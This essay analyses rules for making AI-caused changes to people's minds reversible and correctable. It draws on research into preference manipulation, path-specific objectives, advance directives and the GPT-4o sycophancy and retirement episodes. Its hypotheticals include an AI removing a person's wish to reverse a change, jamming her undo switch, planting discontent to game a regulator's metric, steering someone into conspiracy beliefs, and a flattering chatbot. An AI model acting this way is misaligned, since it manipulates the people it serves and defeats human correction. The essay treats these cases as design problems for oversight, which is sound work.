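The table compares four changes. All its figures are invented for illustration, and in every row one change in ten turns out bad.

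| Illustrative case | Undo works if someone asks (c) | Someone asks if the change is bad (b) | Someone asks if the change is good (g) | Overall chance that someone asks | Correction chance (c × b) | Worth of the way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cured depression | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.855 | 8.55 |
| Contentment without the wish to leave | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change with built-in discontent | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.297 | 2.97 |
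| Irreversible operation | 0 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.099 | 0 | 0 |

The contentment is Ruth's. The built-in discontent is a vague restlessness that the AI adds to a change, which makes three people in ten ask to go back whether or not the change was good for them. The last three columns follow from the others, if leaving a bad change in place costs 100:

overall chance that someone asks = 0.1 × b + 0.9 × g

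worth of the way back = 0.1 × c × b × 100

Suppose the path rule requires c to be at least 0.9, the asking rule requires an overall chance of asking of at least 0.2, and the correction rule requires c × b to be at least 0.8. The path rule allows the cure, the contentment and the built-in discontent. The asking rule allows only the discontent, and the correction rule allows only the cure.

The path rule has two advantages. A checker can test the way back on volunteers, and then on each patient, without judging which lives go well. The rule also lets an AI cure people, since a cured patient who can stop the treatment has a way back even if he never takes it. But Ruth's contentment scores higher on this rule than the cure does, even though its correction chance is 0.

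The asking rule forbids the contentment, and it is easy to apply because a regulator can count requests without deciding which changes were bad. Its main fault is that it also forbids successful cures, because few people want to reverse them. Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 would allow the cure, but the rule would still penalise an AI for making fewer mistakes. If just one cure in a hundred were bad, the overall chance of asking would fall to 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02, and the rule would forbid the cure again.

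It also rewards planting discontent. Out of 1,000 people with the built-in restlessness, 100 have a bad change and 30 of them ask to go back, while 900 have a good change and 270 of them ask. One request in ten comes from someone the change harmed, which is also the share of harmed people in the whole group, so a request gives no information about whether the change was bad. With the cure, 90 of the 99 requests come from people the change harmed. The restlessness also leads people to undo good changes. If a person loses 20 by undoing a good change, the average loss is 0.9 × 0.30 × 0.99 × 20, or about 5.35 per person, which is more than the 2.97 that the way back is worth.

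The correction rule avoids both faults in the table but needs an amendment. If the AI made the restlessness so strong that nine people in ten asked to go back, whether the change was good or bad, the correction chance would be 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891, and the change would pass. A drafter can prevent this by also capping g, for instance at 0.05.

Measuring the correction chance takes many patients, because only the bad cases count. If the AI treats 100 patients and 10 of the cures are bad, a checker might find that 9 of those 10 patients asked to go back. That matches the 0.90 in the table, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.56 to nearly 1. Even with 1,000 patients and 90 requests from 100 bad cases, it could be as low as 0.82. With a c of 0.95, the correction chance would then be just under 0.8. The checker should also measure c among the bad cases, since switching off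 a stimulator may work least well for the people it has harmed.

The hardest part is deciding which cases are bad. If the checker leaves that decision to the people the AI has changed, anyone as content as Ruth will report no bad change. With no bad cases, b is undefined, and the designers could truthfully say that they had left no known mistake uncorrected. The correction rule therefore needs a standard of "bad" that the change did not produce.

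### Bob's two opinions

The case of Bob, whom a system turns into a conspiracy theorist, shows how hard it is to find such a standard. The usual model of an AI's choices has a set of situations, a set of actions, and a single function that scores each step. The AI tries to maximise the total score. Carroll and colleagues replace the single function with several, one for each "cognitive state" the person might be in, and let the AI's actions change that state. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person scores things, including beliefs, emotions and preferences.

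Bob has two cognitive states, and each scores the AI's actions differently.

| | AI does nothing | AI shows Bob conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob's score for each step | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob's score for each step | −100 | +100 |

Original Bob's scores apply even to times when he would be a conspiracy theorist, and he does not want to see the theories at those times either. Influenced Bob wants to keep seeing them, even at times when he might have stopped believing them.

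In this model, doing nothing for one step restores the original Bob. Influenced Bob therefore has an almost perfect way back, and the path rule would allow the change. But he scores that step at −100, so he would object to the restoration and never ask for it.

Over five steps, original Bob scores constant exposure at −500 and being left alone at +50, while influenced Bob scores them at +500 and −500. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single way of acting is best under all the preferences the person could come to have.

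They then compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose preferences count.

| Preferences that count | What the AI does to original Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each moment | Shows him the theories | Rewards changing people into someone easier to please |
| Those he has at the end | Shows him the theories, even in a run of one step | Gives the AI a free hand, since his earlier objections count for nothing |
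| Those he had at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep an already influenced Bob influenced |
| Those he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him improve on them |
| Those he has at each moment, while the AI may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | May leave the AI with little to do |
| Those he has now, counting only the current step | Leaves him alone | Favours clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |
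| One set that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to make that choice |
| All those he could come to have, each as a veto | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing at all |

The last notion, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is the strictest. The AI may act only if, under every set of preferences the person could reach, they would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, the AI must choose one where any change that is better under one set of preferences is worse under another. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

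Preferences from before the change seem a natural standard for a correction rule because the AI did not influence them, but they can be harmful, as two of the paper's examples show. In one, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a man called Charlie, who at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. Judged by those preferences, curing him would be a bad change, and a chatbot that kept maximising them would encourage the patterns, even if he would have come to question them later.

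In the other example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. If an AI pushes him into it, he will hate being a poet, but every miserable year will count as a success by his starting preferences.

Giving every set of preferences a veto does not always protect people either. In another of the paper's examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. This is better than doing nothing by every set of preferences he could reach, so no veto applies. Yet by the preferences he has at the time, his score falls from −1 to −5, because he is anxious and still short of his target. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess.

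If the scores are right, Bob gains more from becoming a conspiracy theorist than he loses at the start. Carroll and colleagues point out that accepting the change on this basis assumes we can add up scores over time and compare the scores of two different selves, and philosophers dispute both. They also imagine original Bob increasing the weight of his objection until it outweighs everything influenced Bob would gain. Influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in return, and the two could continue this way forever.

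Carroll and colleagues' strongest argument is a second story with the same numbers as Bob's. An AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired. She scores the nudge at −100 when tired and +100 once energised, and when energised she wants the AI to nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people would let the AI nudge Diana but would not let it show Bob conspiracy theories, so their reasons must depend on something other than these scores, though Carroll and colleagues note that the nudge could also be paternalistic. A drafter therefore has to put the standard of "bad" into the rule, because the AI cannot work it out from preferences alone.

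### Where a standard of "bad" could come from

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that the veto notion makes alignment trivial, because doing nothing always satisfies it and following it would probably mean doing nothing in most real cases. Carroll and colleagues had already conceded that the notion is conservative, and said that if no action passes, the designers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all. That is a reasonable answer for a recommender, but a worse one for a doctor, who would have to leave the depressed patient untreated.

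Kanwal and Tran think that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and often fine, so the task is to govern it. One constraint they propose, reflective endorsement, limits how dissatisfied a person may be with everything that happened, judged by her final preferences. This would catch a change that people come to regret. But it cannot supply the standard that a correction rule needs, because the change itself produced Ruth's final preferences, and if she is thoroughly contented she would score zero for dissatisfaction.

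Researchers who study real conversations face the same difficulty. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots can disempower their users, gives instructions for telling distorted values from values that have developed normally. Signs of distortion include a user later feeling "talked into" a moral position, or adopting the AI's framing wholesale and then rejecting it. Signs of normal development include pushing back, reaching a view that fits one's deeper commitments, and feeling that the decision was one's own. The instructions attribute a value shift to the AI only if there is evidence that the user connects their regret or discomfort to its influence. This requirement is a sensible way to avoid false accusations, but it would miss cases where the AI had removed the user's regret.

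How a preference changed may be a better guide. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should take account of legitimate changes in people's moral preferences and sometimes ignore illegitimate ones, for instance by favouring the judgments people made after deliberating over all the information. To tell the two apart, the AI's designers have to understand what caused the change. We would be less suspicious of Ruth's improved mood if it had come from talking to friends rather than from an electric current.

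People also have opinions about what causes their preferences to change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish *meta-preferences*, about what one's preferences should be, from *preference-change preferences*, about how one comes to have them. A man with racist instincts may wish he didn't have them, which is a meta-preference. He might also accept being argued out of them but refuse to have them removed by subliminal messages, which is a preference-change preference. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express such wishes, and suggest letting people score the change from one set of preferences to another.

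A drafter could build a standard from these two kinds of preference if the person records them before the change. Ruth might list outcomes that would make the change a mistake and that other people could observe, such as losing touch with her sister or giving up her work. She might also rule out certain methods, including any that would stop her from noticing that something was wrong. A change would then count as bad if it led to one of those outcomes or used one of those methods. If someone other than the AI helped her write the list, the AI would have no influence on it.

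This standard can count a good change as bad, because Ruth may discover that she was wrong about what matters, just as someone who has never been happy may be wrong about happiness. The damage is limited because a bad verdict under the correction rule only decides which cases go into the calculation of b and doesn't reverse anything by itself. The list is harder to rely on when the AI is treating a condition that shapes what the person writes. A severely depressed man might write that nothing would make the treatment worthwhile. A checker would do better to ask what he cared about before he fell ill, or what he wants for his children. Franklin and colleagues also warn that, for everyone, a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one.

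### Limiting how far a change can go

A drafter who doubts that anyone can define "bad" might try to make mistakes smaller. Kanwal and Tran's constraint of *bounded influence* limits how far an AI may shift a person's preferences. They compare the preferences she would have, on average, under the AI's policy with those she would have under a baseline policy, and measure the gap at each time step t:

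gap(t) = distance between her expected preferences with the AI and her expected preferences under the baseline

The sum of the gaps over the whole period must stay within a budget, B, and no single gap may exceed a cap, δ.

Suppose a questionnaire measures how much Ruth values being undisturbed, from 0 to 10, and that under the baseline she would stay at 4. Let B be 10, let δ be 5, and measure once a month for a year. If the AI moves her to 5 and keeps her there, the gaps add up to 12, which exceeds the budget. If it moves her to 8 for two months and then lets her return to 4, they add up to 8, which is within the budget. The budget therefore favours temporary changes, so it is loosely related to a reversibility constraint.

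Any lasting change, however small, will exceed any fixed budget if the period is long enough, which creates a problem for cures. Curing a depression that would otherwise have continued for thirty years would use up far more of the budget than a cure lasting one month, so a drafter would have to set the period carefully or give cures a different baseline. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on the setting, and that in education it might be what a human tutor would do. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is suitable for preventing manipulation but not for people whose preferences already contain a harm, such as addiction.

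The formula needs repairs before anyone could use it. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap at any time. An AI could open the whole gap of 5 in a single month without exceeding the cap. To limit speed, the rule should cap how much the gap grows each month.

Comparing average preferences can also miss influence. If an AI had an even chance of moving Ruth's preferences up by 3 or down by 3, their average would not change, and the formula would give zero influence. The rule should measure the distance for each possible outcome and then take the average.

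A good reason to want a speed limit is that a slow change gives a person time to object while she still has most of her old standards. Slowness helps most when her motive to undo the change is the last thing the change erodes. Suppose a harmful change arrives in ten monthly steps, and Ruth has a 20 percent chance of objecting at each step. The chance that she objects at some point is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89. But if the change wears away her reasons for objecting, so that the 20 percent chance halves every month, the chance that she ever objects is only about 0.35.

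Even with these repairs, the distance between two sets of preferences doesn't measure how much the difference matters. Recovery from depression may change almost everything a man wants, whereas removing Ruth's wish to press a switch might change only one answer on a long questionnaire. A limit on size would forbid his recovery and allow the AI to remove her wish. Bounded influence therefore can't replace the correction rule, but it is a useful addition because it reduces the harm from mistakes that nobody corrects.

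### Removing the AI's reason to prevent a request

Neither a budget nor a chance for correction changes what the AI stands to gain. An AI that earns credit for Ruth's good mood has a reason to stop her from wanting her old mood back. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) shows how to remove this kind of reason by changing how designers score the AI's actions.

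They begin with diagrams in which arrows show what affects what. An AI has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. In Ruth's case, one chain runs from the AI's choice of stimulation to her wish to go back, then to whether she presses the switch, and then to the credit the AI earns. A *path-specific objective* scores each action as though the first arrow in that chain did not exist. Her wish still affects the score, but the calculation uses the wish she would have had under a default action, so the AI gains nothing by altering it.

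Suppose the AI can use plain stimulation, which is worth 10, or a version worth 9 that also removes Ruth's wish to go back. Before the change, the designers estimate a 30 percent chance that she will want to go back, in which case the AI earns nothing.

| | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stimulation | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Stimulation that also removes the wish | 1 × 9 = 9 | 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 |

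The ordinary AI removes the wish, although Ruth's mood is better with plain stimulation. The path-specific AI chooses the plain version.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a simple game in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 and a short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. A path-specific agent, whose score treats the person as still standing on the path, takes the long route. If one of its occasional random moves knocks the person into the river, the path-specific agent then takes the short route. So it responds to where the person is but has no reason to move them. We would want the same from an AI that looks after Ruth. If she comes to want her old mood back, the AI should act on that wish, but it should have no reason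 to create or prevent it.

They call the protected part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's wish to reverse a change fits both conditions. Designers also need some way to estimate what it would have been, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three:

- simulate how it would develop under a trusted default policy;
- apply a rule for how it usually develops;
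- freeze it at its starting value.

Ruth's 30 percent is an example of freezing. Freezing is the easiest method, but it would not reflect a change of mind that had nothing to do with the AI.

*Human Control* (2023) treats a related method, causal indifference, as a special case of the same idea. Under this method, an agent must prepare for a shutdown instruction without trying to influence whether it comes. The agent plans for a fixed mixture of worlds, some with the instruction and some without, and ignores its own power to change the odds. For Ruth, the instruction would be a request to undo the change, and the AI would have to plan for that request even if it expected never to receive one.

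Removing the incentive does not guarantee that her wish survives. In the second row of the last table, if the version that removes the wish were worth 11 instead of 9, its path-specific score would be 0.7 × 11, or 7.7, and the AI would choose it. The wish would be gone even though the AI was not trying to remove it. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only when the protected thing is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it, and they think stability is hard to prove.

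They found instability in their own second experiment, a simulation of a system that recommends articles. Users become more interested in whatever topics they see, so an ordinary recommender gradually makes their tastes more predictable. Three versions of the path-specific method slowed this drift without meaningful loss of accuracy but did not stop it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues use a wider definition of an incentive to influence people. Under their definition, an objective creates this incentive if all its best policies change how preferences develop, whether or not the AI gains from the change.

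The method would also fail Ruth if it protected only her wish. An AI that believes she is better off feeling content could jam the switch without changing her wish. She would then stay in her raised mood whatever she wanted, and plain stimulation would score the full 10 instead of 7. The designers would have to treat the switch as delicate too, or keep the path rule and test it with the AI shut down. Farquhar and colleagues also note that beliefs and similar mental states are hard to observe, that the calculation generally needs a simulator or strong assumptions once effects extend beyond one step, and that deciding what to protect is an ethical choice.

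A simpler remedy is to stop the AI from planning far enough ahead to benefit from influencing the person. Carroll and colleagues prove that in simple cases with two sets of preferences and no way back, an AI that maximises total satisfaction over time will influence the person if the run is long enough and the influenced person's average score is higher. The initial loss happens once, while the gains keep accumulating. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that makes the agent responsible only for the current step and adds a score for how much the designers approve of that step. It proves that such an agent has no incentive to control anything that happens later, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward.

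An AI trained this way would gain nothing from Ruth's being content next year. But it would still have a reason to influence whoever approves its current step, so that person should not be Ruth after the change. A short horizon can also hide costs. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which pleases users now but makes them distrust the service later. An agent that considers only the current step will always choose clickbait because it ignores that later distrust. The drafter therefore has to choose a horizon that suits the kind of influence they fear most, and contentment that removes the wish to leave is a long-term influence.

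### Setting the level

The threshold of 0.8 for the correction chance was arbitrary, but a drafter can derive one from the size of the loss that people are willing to accept. Let p be the chance that a change is bad, and L the loss if nobody undoes it. Then

expected loss from uncorrected mistakes = p × (1 − c × b) × L

With p at 0.1 and L at 100, the cure in the first table has an expected loss of 1.45, the built-in discontent 7.03, and the contentment and the irreversible operation 10 each. If people will accept an expected loss of at most T, the correction chance must satisfy

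c × b ≥ 1 − T / (p × L)

When T is 2, this gives 1 − 2/10, which is the 0.8 used above. The requirement falls as the stakes fall. If a limit on influence reduced the worst loss from 100 to 20, the same calculation would give 0, so no correction would be necessary. Kanwal and Tran similarly argue, in general terms, that requirements on an AI should grow with its influence.

The formula also allows some changes that nobody can undo. If a routine operation to remove an inflamed appendix is a mistake one time in 200, and the loss from a mistake is 100, the expected loss is only 0.5. The formula therefore correctly allows the operation, which a plain path rule would have forbidden.

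Everything then depends on p, and the AI should not estimate it, because an AI that is wrong about what is good for people will also be wrong about how often it is wrong. For most treatments, a drafter can use the record of past patients, but their satisfaction is poor evidence when the treatment itself produces satisfaction. For any change that affects how a person judges her own life, it would be prudent to set p by rule at a cautious figure such as 0.1, and to lower it only on evidence from people who have compared both states or from outcomes that do not depend on anyone's mood.

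A drafter could then combine these parts in one rule. The way back must work in tests without the AI, the chance that a bad change gets corrected must be high enough for the stakes, and few people whose change was good should ask to reverse it. The designers should decide in advance what counts as "bad" and score the AI so that it gains nothing by changing anyone's wish to reverse or by interfering with the switch.

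Making Ruth content fails this rule as long as she is the only one who can ask for the change to be undone. Her switch works 99 times in 100, so for the correction chance to reach 0.8, someone else who is entitled to ask, and whom the AI has not made content, would have to do so in at least 81 percent of the cases where such a change is bad.

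## Deciding who may undo a change its subject wants to keep

Ruth will never ask for her old mood back, so if the change was a mistake, anyone who undoes it will have to do so over her objection. The decision could belong to Ruth as she was before the change, a trustee, the company that built the AI, a public authority, or the AI itself. Only the earlier Ruth could claim that the decision was Ruth's own, and she could make it by leaving an instruction.

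### An instruction from before the change

The day before her operation, Ruth might write, "If I have lost touch with my sister in five years' time, turn this off, whatever I say then." Doctors call such an instruction an advance directive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that a directive can name someone to decide for a patient who has lost the ability to decide, or set out what the decision-maker should do. When Ruth writes hers, the AI has not yet influenced her wishes, and the life in question is her own. But five years later Ruth will be cheerful and clear-headed and will say that she has changed her mind, which we normally let people do.

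In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise to refuse, even if he begs her. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that her husband is only a corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

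Most of us think that a person of sound mind can release us from a promise we made to him, whatever the promise says. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. You may still refuse cigarettes to a smoker who once made you promise to refuse him, but Parfit thinks this is because addiction clouds his judgment. The Russian's judgment isn't clouded, so his wife can think the promise still holds only if she believes she made it to somebody else, the young man she married, who is no longer there to release her. Parfit finds this way of thinking natural, though he admits there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins.

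Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that if the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to give away the older man's land, because on Parfit's account one self can't bind another by a promise. Twenty years will probably have changed the wife too, so by the same reasoning she need not keep her younger self's promise. Beck adds that the husband keeps some right to release her, because he has lost his socialism but not all his memories, traits and projects.

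The objection is even stronger in Ruth's case. If the contented Ruth is the same person who wrote the instruction, she can withdraw it. If she is someone new, the old Ruth has no more right to control her brain than a stranger has, and pressing the switch would end the new Ruth in the same sense that the young Russian ended. A drafter should therefore not base an advance instruction on the idea of successive selves. The smoker is a better model, because if the change has damaged Ruth's judgment about whether to keep it, her sister can still enforce the instruction without pretending that Ruth is someone else.

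### Whose wishes count

Philosophers have argued about this most closely in the case of dementia. A woman who prizes her intellect might write that she does not want doctors to prolong her life if she becomes demented. She later develops dementia, forgets why her intellect mattered to her, and enjoys gardening and music. If she then falls seriously ill, should the doctors treat her?

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, says that whether to follow an instruction a patient gave before developing dementia depends on why we respect people's choices. If we respect them because people generally know their own interests best, her instruction carries little weight, since people are poor judges of circumstances they have never been in. Dworkin rejects this view because we also let people do things they admit are bad for them, such as smoking. He thinks autonomy matters because it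 lets each person shape a whole life by her own values. How doctors treat the patient at the end is part of her life, so her instruction should stand.

Dworkin tests this with a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If he begs while competent, Dworkin would give him the blood, even if everyone is sure he will be appalled tomorrow. If the accident that made the transfusion necessary has also deranged him, and he would be appalled on recovering, Dworkin would withhold it. So an instruction lapses only when its author makes a new decision while still competent. Dworkin admits that this has "austere consequences". On this view, respecting a demented patient's autonomy can require refusing her pleas for treatment, though he allows that there may be other good reasons to grant them.

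Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. She gives some of her reasons in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018). People tend to overestimate how much an illness or injury would harm their wellbeing, and many adjust to a new disability better than healthy people expect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she had also argued that a decision made now can affect only the patient's present and future. Dworkin answers that some of a person's interests last even after the person stops being aware of them. Just as we can preserve a dead sailor's wooden boat for his sake, we can spare a woman with dementia the indignity she feared, even though she no longer understands it.

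Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), disputes Dworkin's premise that demented patients have lost the capacity for autonomy. She divides this capacity into two abilities, holding values and working out how to act on them, and argues that a patient can keep the first after losing the second. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may be too confused to arrange a family visit but still care deeply about her family. Jaworska thinks that as long as the woman can value things, others should treat her according to her present values, and that part of a surrogate's job is to help her act on them.

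All three were writing about illness, so we have to infer what they would say about contentment that an AI engineered.

Dworkin would probably side with the contented Ruth. She manages her own affairs and gives the same answer every year, so her refusal looks like the competent Witness's change of mind. But he also says that someone may have lost the relevant capacity if her choices are "radically discontinuous" with her earlier values, and that autonomy lets us lead our lives "rather than being led along them". An AI that gave Ruth the wish to stay as she is has led her along. This second reading seems closer to the purpose of his theory, although nobody in his examples sets out to change the patient's mind. Either way, he would require an instruction in which Ruth had considered this situation, and would not accept her sister's guess about what she would have wanted.

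Dresser would probably leave Ruth alone, because she enjoys her life, switching the stimulator off would distress her, and before the operation she may have underestimated how good the new mood would be. But an AI could pass this test every time by making people enjoy whatever it had done to them. Dresser's patients adapted to their condition by themselves, so their enjoyment is better evidence. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that respecting a person's autonomy means honouring only the desires she has now. On that view, an AI could likewise cancel any instruction by removing the desire behind it.

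Jaworska's answer depends on whether the person can still value things after the change. The woman who pressed her pain-control button for whole days may have kept her cravings but lost much of that ability, in which case her earlier wishes might govern. Ruth still values things, so her present values would govern. But the values that survive dementia are usually ones the patient already held, whereas an AI can add new ones. A drafter could adapt the test by giving authority to the values Ruth held before the change and still holds. If she still loves her sister but no longer notices that they have drifted apart, a trustee could help her act on that love, much as a surrogate might arrange the family visit.

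That approach fails if the change has replaced every value that bears on the question. The earlier self then has the better claim, because deferring to the new wishes would give the most protection to whoever had engineered them most thoroughly.

The law is a bigger obstacle. Meier and D'Sa point out that a competent patient's earlier decision can't bind her, and that having a neurostimulator doesn't make her incompetent. Under the English test, a patient only has to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision. Ruth can do all of this, so her earlier instruction would have no force in a clinic.

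A drafter could avoid this problem by restricting the AI. Suppose the AI has permission to stimulate Ruth's brain for five years. When the permission expires, the current stops, and only Ruth in her old mood can renew the permission. Since this rule governs the AI, it doesn't need a law that lets Ruth bind her later self. It works only for changes that need continuing support, and it would need an exception for patients whom a sudden stop would endanger.

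### When her answers conflict

If a doctor can ask Ruth with the stimulator on and again with it off, Ruth may give different answers. Meier and D'Sa offer five strategies for such conflicts over other treatments, and a doctor can also apply them to decisions about the stimulation itself.

| What the doctor does | For | Against | If she can't easily return to her baseline state |
|---|---|---|---|
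| Follows the answer she gives in the device's usual state | It matches how she normally lives | Her settings may change later | Always favours keeping the change |
| Follows her latest answer | She has had the most time to reflect | She may have spent little time in that state | Always favours keeping the change |
| Follows her earliest answer | It often reflects her usual state | She has had the least time to reflect, and the law would have to change | Works if someone recorded it before the change |
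| Records her reasons in each state and shows them to her in the other | It gives the most detailed picture | It takes a lot of time, and she has no neutral viewpoint | Works in one direction only |
| Alters the options until she gives the same answer in both states | It removes the conflict | There may be no such option, or too little choice left | Nobody can confirm that the answers match |

Meier and D'Sa don't say which preference should prevail, because that would require settling what makes a preference authentic, and a device can itself become part of a person's identity over time. For a decision about the stimulation itself, following the preference Ruth has in her usual state is circular, since her raised mood is usual only because of the change. Their objection that the earliest answer comes at an arbitrary moment is weaker here, because the day before the change is the last time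 Ruth can answer without the AI's influence.

Showing a person his earlier reasons helps most if he has to reply to them. If a man whom a system turned into a conspiracy theorist can answer his old objections with evidence he would have accepted at the time, the change looks more like learning. Just finding his former self naive settles nothing. But someone else has to judge his reply.

### A trustee's two kinds of mistake

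A trustee can respond to things that Ruth did not foresee when she wrote her instruction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two standards for people who decide on a patient's behalf. Under substituted judgment, they reconstruct what the patient would have wanted. Under best interests, they choose what would be good for her. To apply the first, Ruth's trustee would need to know whether to reconstruct the wishes of Ruth before or after the change. If the trustee applied the second, their own idea of a good life would influence the decision. The choice of trustee is also difficult, because her sister knows her best but may miss the old Ruth, and a doctor without that stake would hardly know her.

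A trustee can err by leaving a bad change in place or by undoing a good one. Take contentment without the wish to leave, and suppose as before that one change in ten is bad and that the undo works 99 percent of the time. Count either error as a loss of 100. Let h be the share of bad changes that the trustee orders undone, and f the share of good ones. Then

loss avoided = 0.1 × h × 0.99 × 100

harm done = 0.9 × f × 0.99 × 100

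| Who decides | h | f | Loss avoided | Harm done | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fairly careful trustee | 50% | 5% | 4.95 | 4.455 | +0.495 |
| A less careful trustee | 50% | 10% | 4.95 | 8.91 | −3.96 |
| A trustee who tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 4.95 | 44.55 | −39.60 |
| Three less careful trustees, by majority vote | 50% | 2.8% | 4.95 | 2.49 | +2.46 |

There are nine good changes for every bad one, so a trustee does more good than harm only if h, the chance of undoing a bad change, is more than nine times f, the chance of undoing a good one. The less careful trustee is worse than no trustee at all. A panel of three such trustees does better, because a good change is lost only if at least two of them make the same mistake. This works only if they judge independently, and three trustees who all rely on a file that the AI prepared may well make the same mistake.

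A correction chance of 0.8 requires a trustee to find 81 percent of bad cases, and none of these trustees does. One who did would break even only if f stayed below 9 percent. Few people could be that accurate by looking at a contented woman and judging whether her life was going well. The trustee would need the list of bad outcomes that Ruth wrote beforehand and a way to check for them that doesn't depend on her or the AI.

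Making the order temporary would reduce the harm from mistakes. Suppose a trustee could order only a week without stimulation, after which Ruth would choose for herself. If an unnecessary week does her 5 units of harm instead of 100, ordering a week in 10 percent of the good cases does harm of about 0.45 instead of 8.91. The benefit then depends on whether people with a bad change choose to stay in their old mood once they are back in it. A trustee can't legally impose even a week on a competent adult, so this power would have to be a condition of letting the AI make the change.

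### The developer, and the case of GPT-4o

An AI's developer can undo a change for everyone at once and sees evidence from all its users. 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese log of incidents involving AI companies, records that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, days after releasing it. No trustee could have acted so quickly for so many people. But a developer also has revenue to protect and may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

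Users resisted when OpenAI later removed GPT-4o itself from ChatGPT, on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Many had grown attached to the older model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a popular Reddit post whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Others announced they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*.

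By that Sunday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reported its return on 13 August. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that Altman conceded the company had "underestimated" how much people cared about GPT-4o's qualities. Roytburg's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (2025) attributes the backlash to GPT-5's colder persona. Altman also said that usage would guide how long OpenAI kept GPT-4o.

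There was also evidence that the model might be harming people. In November 2025, lawyers filed seven lawsuits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, citing the Associated Press, says the plaintiffs accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too flattering and psychologically manipulative.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered more of the warmth and control over style that users had asked for, and that only 0.1 percent of users (100,000 in every 100 million) still chose GPT-4o each day. It acknowledged that losing the model would frustrate some of them. This time it did not reverse its decision, though business customers could keep using GPT-4o in their own custom chatbots until 3 April (*Retiring GPT-4o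 and other ChatGPT models*).

Some users tried to get around the decision by building their own versions of GPT-4o, as Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026) reported in Fortune three days before the retirement. Eight months later, the campaign to save the model was still going, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. One campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that people could run it themselves. Developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end on 14 January 2027.

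The comparison with Ruth is imperfect, since OpenAI withdrew a product and did not restore anyone's earlier wishes. Nor did anyone establish how many users GPT-4o had changed, or whether for the worse. But the case shows that a developer can carry out a reversal over its users' objections. GPT-4o's users could use the model only as long as OpenAI allowed it, like someone who depends on Pettit's doorkeeper.

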